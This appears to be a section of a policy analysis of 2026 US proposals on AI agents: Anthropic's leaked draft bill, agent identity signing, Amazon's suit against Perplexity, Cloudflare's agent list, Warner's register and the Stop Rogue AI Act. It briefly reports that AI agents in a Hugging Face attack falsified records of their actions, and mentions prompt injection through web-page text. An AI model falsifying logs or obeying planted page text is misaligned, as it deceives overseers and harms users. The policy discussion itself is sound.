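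Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken its own first steps towards the other principles. Those actions are better evidence of sincerity than the essay. Speed limits would be the most burdensome part of the proposal for a leading developer, but they could also help it the most if they applied to everyone and preserved its lead.

On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the leaked text. EconoTimes reports that he said staff had written it after requests from congressional offices, and that it was not a formal bill. He said that the staff had gone beyond their task by turning a set of concepts into a complete document, and that its language on state laws was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, and that he would join its state and federal lobbying in person over the coming months.

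The admission is embarrassing but also convenient, because it distances the chief executive from an unpopular bill. It is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that the bill represented the framework and that Congress should act on it. If the staff had exceeded their instructions, nobody at Anthropic said so until critics had attacked the bill.

Even if Amodei's account is accurate, the draft bill is still evidence of what Anthropic lobbied for. Legislators received it from the company's representatives and had no way of knowing that Amodei, who wrote the June essay, had never looked at it. A company's essays and bill drafts can come from different people with different priorities, so critics and admirers who quote Amodei's essays to prove what Anthropic wants from Congress are using a weaker source than the draft.

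Anthropic's influence may also have reached the Senate. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that people familiar with the matter thought a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a Punchbowl report that the three had been close to proposing it when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. If that is right, one company could delay the most promising safety bill in Congress. Knowing whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or a weaker bill would reveal more about its aims than either the essays or the leaked draft, but the report doesn't include this.

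## Lists of approved AI agents

A dispute in 2026 concerned which AI agents may use a website on a customer's behalf, for example to shop or change account settings. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft deal instead with the companies that build powerful models. A website, a security company or a government agency can keep a list of the agents it accepts. Whoever controls such a list can use it to block competitors' agents as well as dangerous ones.

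### How an agent proves its identity

Browsers and agents normally describe themselves to a website in a line of text called a user-agent string. Anyone can write anything in that line, so a site that relies on it turns away honest agents and admits dishonest ones. A digital signature is much harder to fake:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of linked codes called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, usually on its own website, so that anyone can see whose key it is.
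2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs the request with the private key. The signature covers the website's name and an expiry time, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere or much later.
3. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced it.
4. The website admits the agent, limits what it can do, or refuses it.

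Signing costs little, even for a one-person startup, because the method is public and the software is free. The threat to competition is that a website can refuse an agent that has identified itself honestly.

A valid signature also shows only who runs an agent, not whether it will behave. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that language models sometimes mistake text on a web page for their user's instructions. An agent that a dishonest seller misleads with such text still signs its requests correctly, and so does a rogue agent with access to its operator's key. In both cases, the website can still identify the key and block it.

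### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

In 2025, the AI startup Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for the user. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, an opinion for the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, Smith (2026) writes that the agent takes screenshots of the Amazon page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on how to navigate the site.

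Before Perplexity released its agent, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity decided not to identify the agent in the user-agent string. Identifying it there would have let Amazon block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission. It also said Perplexity's agent created security risks and might not choose the best price or delivery method. Perplexity answered that the customer was the one using Amazon, and that Perplexity's software only helped, as a browser does when it fills in an address. According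 to Jones Day (2026), another law firm, Perplexity also called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competing AI product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

Amazon has a commercial interest in keeping such agents out. It launched its own agents in 2025, including Buy for Me, which places orders on other retailers' websites. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) relays a report that some technology companies object to outside agents because fewer human visitors could mean less advertising revenue. Even a safe agent could cost Amazon money by ignoring its advertisements. Amazon had changed its website's code to keep competing agents out, although its chief executive said he was open to admitting them.

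In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. The appeals court suspended the order, then cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Smith wrote that the hacking law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without permission. The customer had accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help, and Perplexity's servers had never communicated with them directly. He warned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that interpretation.

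The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. Amazon had not shown that customers would blame it for a purchase made by an agent they had chosen. These findings concern a temporary order, so Amazon can still present better evidence when the case continues in the district court.

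Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, calling the agent "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court ruling on Perplexity's AI shopping agent concerned two hacking laws and the evidence in one case. It is too narrow to support the conclusion in Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that no statute lets websites bar agents. The court left open whether a company that controlled its agent more closely could be liable, and whether Amazon could sue on other grounds. It also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for customers.

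Amazon therefore lost one legal tool against competing agents, but Perplexity did not gain a right to enter the store. Perplexity would have been worse off if agents had to sign their requests, because Amazon could have recognised its agent and refused it every time. But Perplexity's secrecy also caused a problem, because a website can't easily limit a faulty agent that it can't recognise. A rule that requires agents to identify themselves is much fairer to newcomers if it also stops platforms from refusing them without a good reason.

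### Cloudflare's verified bots and signed agents

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, handles traffic for roughly a fifth of the web. It keeps a list of "verified bots", automated programs that identify themselves and follow its rules. In August 2025 it added a category of "signed agents", which act for a user and sign their requests. Websites that use Cloudflare can admit the agents on its list and block unknown ones. The first signed agents included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and agents from smaller companies such as Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI developers.

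Critics complained that developers would need one company's approval to reach much of the web. Earlier that month, Cloudflare had accused Perplexity of disguising its web crawlers to get around websites' refusals. Cloudflare ruled on its own accusation and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused crawling with requests made for users, and had blamed Perplexity for another company's traffic.

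Cloudflare responds to the gatekeeper complaint by saying that the signing method is an open standard anyone can use without Cloudflare, and that website owners decide which agents to admit. In October 2025 it also proposed a common format in which anyone could publish a list of agents and their keys.

That answer is convincing about the technology but less so about the market. Few website owners have time to investigate hundreds of agents, so many will accept Cloudflare's judgement. The websites that kept Google and dropped its competitors in 2018 made a similar choice without any law requiring it. Competing lists would help if websites could switch between them easily. Cloudflare has less reason than Amazon to exclude a shopping agent, because it does not run a shop. But it earns money by helping websites control automated visitors, so it benefits when website owners worry about unknown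 agents.

### Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft bill in June 2026 that would create a public register of agent providers. He formally introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The official record of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists no other sponsor and gives promoting competition as the bill's first purpose. Warner promises in his office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) that startups will be able to compete "on equal terms with the biggest tech companies".

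The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) would give users of a large platform the right to choose an agent to act for them. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. A large platform would have to provide an interface through which the agent could do what its user can do, and a platform with its own agent would have to offer competitors an equivalent interface. The bill covers shops, social networks, personal finance and AI services, so a popular chatbot might have to admit agents from its developer's competitors.

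The register would work as follows:

1. An agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agent uses the interface. The FTC may let the provider simply declare that it meets the standards.
2. Within 180 days, the FTC or an independent body that it recognises evaluates the registration.
3. A user authorises the agent to do particular things. The platform can verify this authorisation, and the user can withdraw it.
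4. The platform can refuse an agent if its provider is not registered, if the agent repeatedly assists fraud or other malicious activity, or if it fails the platform's security standards.
5. The FTC can remove a provider from the register if it or its agents break their duties.

The agent would have to protect the user's data, follow the user's directions and keep records of what it does. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense. Users could not waive these protections, so a provider could not avoid them through its terms of service.

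CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The draft is less specific and calls for proof that a user authorised the agent, and a way to verify the agent's own identity and registration. A shop could check both without the government keeping a list of everyone who uses an agent.

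The draft calls its system registration, but it does not specify whether an agent can start work before the evaluation. If it can, a newcomer loses little time. If the FTC makes the agent wait for approval, the newcomer could spend six months without access to its most important customers and then be refused, which would make the system much closer to licensing.

Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate "door", and does not address agents that control the user's browser, as Perplexity's does. Such an agent could keep operating without registering if the platform did not block it. But the bill lets platforms refuse unregistered agents, so registration could become necessary in practice.

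### What a newcomer would pay and gain

In this invented example, a startup charges each customer $5 a month, or $60 a year, for an agent that shops on large platforms. Registration, certification and record-keeping cost the startup $300,000 a year. The table shows its annual income after these costs, ignoring other expenses.

| What the platforms do | Startup with 2,000 customers | Startup with 100,000 customers |
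|---|---|---|
| Block all outside agents | $0 | $0 |
| Admit all outside agents | $120,000 | $6 million |
| Admit registered agents and refuse the rest | Loses $180,000 if it registers | $5.7 million |

If the platforms were closed before the bill, the larger startup gains $5.7 million from it. If they were already open, the bill costs it $300,000. A startup needs 5,000 customers to cover the cost of registering, so the smaller startup can't afford to register in either case. It gains nothing from the bill if the platforms were closed and loses its whole business if they were open.

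If self-declaration reduced the annual cost to $20,000, the startup with 2,000 customers would keep $100,000, and 334 customers would be enough to cover the cost. The FTC's choice of procedure could therefore matter more to small companies than whether the register exists.

American telephone regulation shows that a register can open a market. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) compares Warner's bill with a 1968 decision that made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network. AT&T responded by requiring many customers to rent a protective device from it first. In the late 1970s, regulators replaced this requirement with a register of equipment that met public technical standards. Manufacturers still had to pay for testing, but they no longer needed a competitor's permission.

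Agents are harder to test than telephones. A telephone works the same way every time, so a laboratory can test whether it will damage the network. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, warns that nobody can yet reliably verify that an agent stays loyal to its user, or keep trustworthy records of why it acted. The lack of a reliable test would favour established companies, as it does with frontier models.

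### The details that decide whom a register favours

Five details would largely determine whether newcomers gain from a register. The June draft handles some of them better than others.

- *Fees.* Small companies benefit if registration is free or the fee rises with revenue. The draft does not set a registration fee. Platforms could charge agents that make unusually heavy use of their systems, but only in reasonable proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. A provider could ask the FTC to review the charge. "Risk" is the most elastic of these terms, because a platform could describe any unfamiliar agent as risky.
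- *Who certifies.* A certifier could not belong to a single agent provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one. But a body that received 40% of its revenue from Google and 40% from Amazon would pass this test. Certification would also create a legal presumption that a provider was meeting its duties, so companies that could afford it would have an advantage in any dispute.
- *Appeal.* A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to explain why to the provider and the FTC. The provider would get about 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, and a startup could run out of money before it won.
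- *Open standards.* The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to identify open protocols for permissions and identity, or publish model standards if none existed. The draft defines an open protocol as one without licence fees or patent restrictions. This would let a startup build one agent for many platforms instead of paying to adapt it to each. Platforms could still write their own security standards, but would have to file them for publication.
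- *Small operators.* Only large platforms would have to open their systems, but every agent provider would have to register, whatever its size. The draft even counts a person who runs an agent solely for their own use. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model and let it order groceries would need to register with the FTC before using a platform's interface. An exemption for personal use and a simple declaration for small companies would remove much of this burden.

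The penalties depend more on a company's size. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a company with millions of users could be fined much more than a startup.

The ban on using customers' data for advertising could either hurt or help large companies. Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to push providers towards subscriptions and other fees. This would hurt companies that rely on targeted advertising, but they could still give an agent away and fund it from other parts of their business, while a startup would usually have to charge.

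The register would also give the FTC considerable power over every provider. Goodman notes that in 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire commissioners at independent agencies, and thinks the FTC may now be less independent than the registration requirement needs it to be. The draft describes how to appeal against a platform's refusal, but lets the FTC set the procedure for removing a provider from the register. A company that lost its registration would lose its guaranteed access to every large platform at once. After the government blocked Anthropic's models in June, neither a startup nor an incumbent could assume that officials would use this power only for safety.

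A right of access is also hard to enforce. Goodman points to the European Union's trouble making Apple and Meta open their products to competitors under its Digital Markets Act. Warner's draft prohibits interface changes that unreasonably undermine outside agents, but the FTC would need engineers to tell sabotage from an ordinary update.

Even with guaranteed access to Amazon, a startup could lose the model its agent runs on. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nearly all the AI startups in one 2025 group at Y Combinator, which trains and funds new companies, depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They want to ban these suppliers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed and quality, a rule similar to the duties once placed on railways and telephone companies. Warner's draft covers services for consumers, so it probably would not stop a developer from cutting off a startup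 that buys access to its model.

The large companies have mixed interests in the bill. Amazon would have to admit competitors' shopping agents, but its own agents would gain access to other large platforms. OpenAI would gain access to shops but might have to open ChatGPT. Sen. Mark Warner's office published statements of support with its July package, but none was for the AI AGENT Act, so they are not evidence that any company asked for the register.

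### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Warner's register would do little about an agent that breaks into a network, because an intruder does not request access through an official interface. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a different kind of list in September after the Hugging Face attack. Their Stop Rogue AI Act would help organisations find, monitor and shut down agents on their own networks.

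Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that NIST would have a year to write the standards. They would cover security tests, continuous checks on agents' actions and tamper-proof logs. Organisations would also keep a constantly updated, machine-readable inventory of all their agents. The bill's sponsors say such lists are necessary because an employee, software supplier or contractor can introduce an agent without the organisation's knowledge.

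The bill's standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies would apply them, and the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to do the same. Nobody would need the government's permission to build or run an agent. Gottheimer's statement that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026) therefore makes it sound much stricter than it is.

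| | AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Stop Rogue AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What goes on the list | Providers of agents that act for users | Agents running on an organisation's network |
| Who keeps the list | The FTC | Each organisation |
| What the list is for | Guaranteed access to large platforms | Finding agents and cutting them off |
| Who must comply | Large platforms and the providers that want access | Mainly federal agencies and contractors |

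The Stop Rogue AI Act would give incumbents little opportunity to exclude competitors, because no outside body would decide which agents may operate. Organisations that use agents would bear most of its costs, which would be hardest on small contractors.

Its safety benefits are limited too. An inventory would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI already knew it was running the agents. Tamper-proof logs would have been more useful, because some of the agents falsified records of their actions. But OpenAI would have had to keep such logs only if a federal contract required it.

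The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names. Two groups that campaign on AI policy, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, also support it. Sabin's list includes none of the largest AI developers.

The security companies would profit from standards that led customers to buy tools for finding and monitoring agents, not from keeping AI startups out of the market. NIST could limit that advantage by publishing a free inventory format and test software, so that a small contractor could comply without buying a particular company's product.
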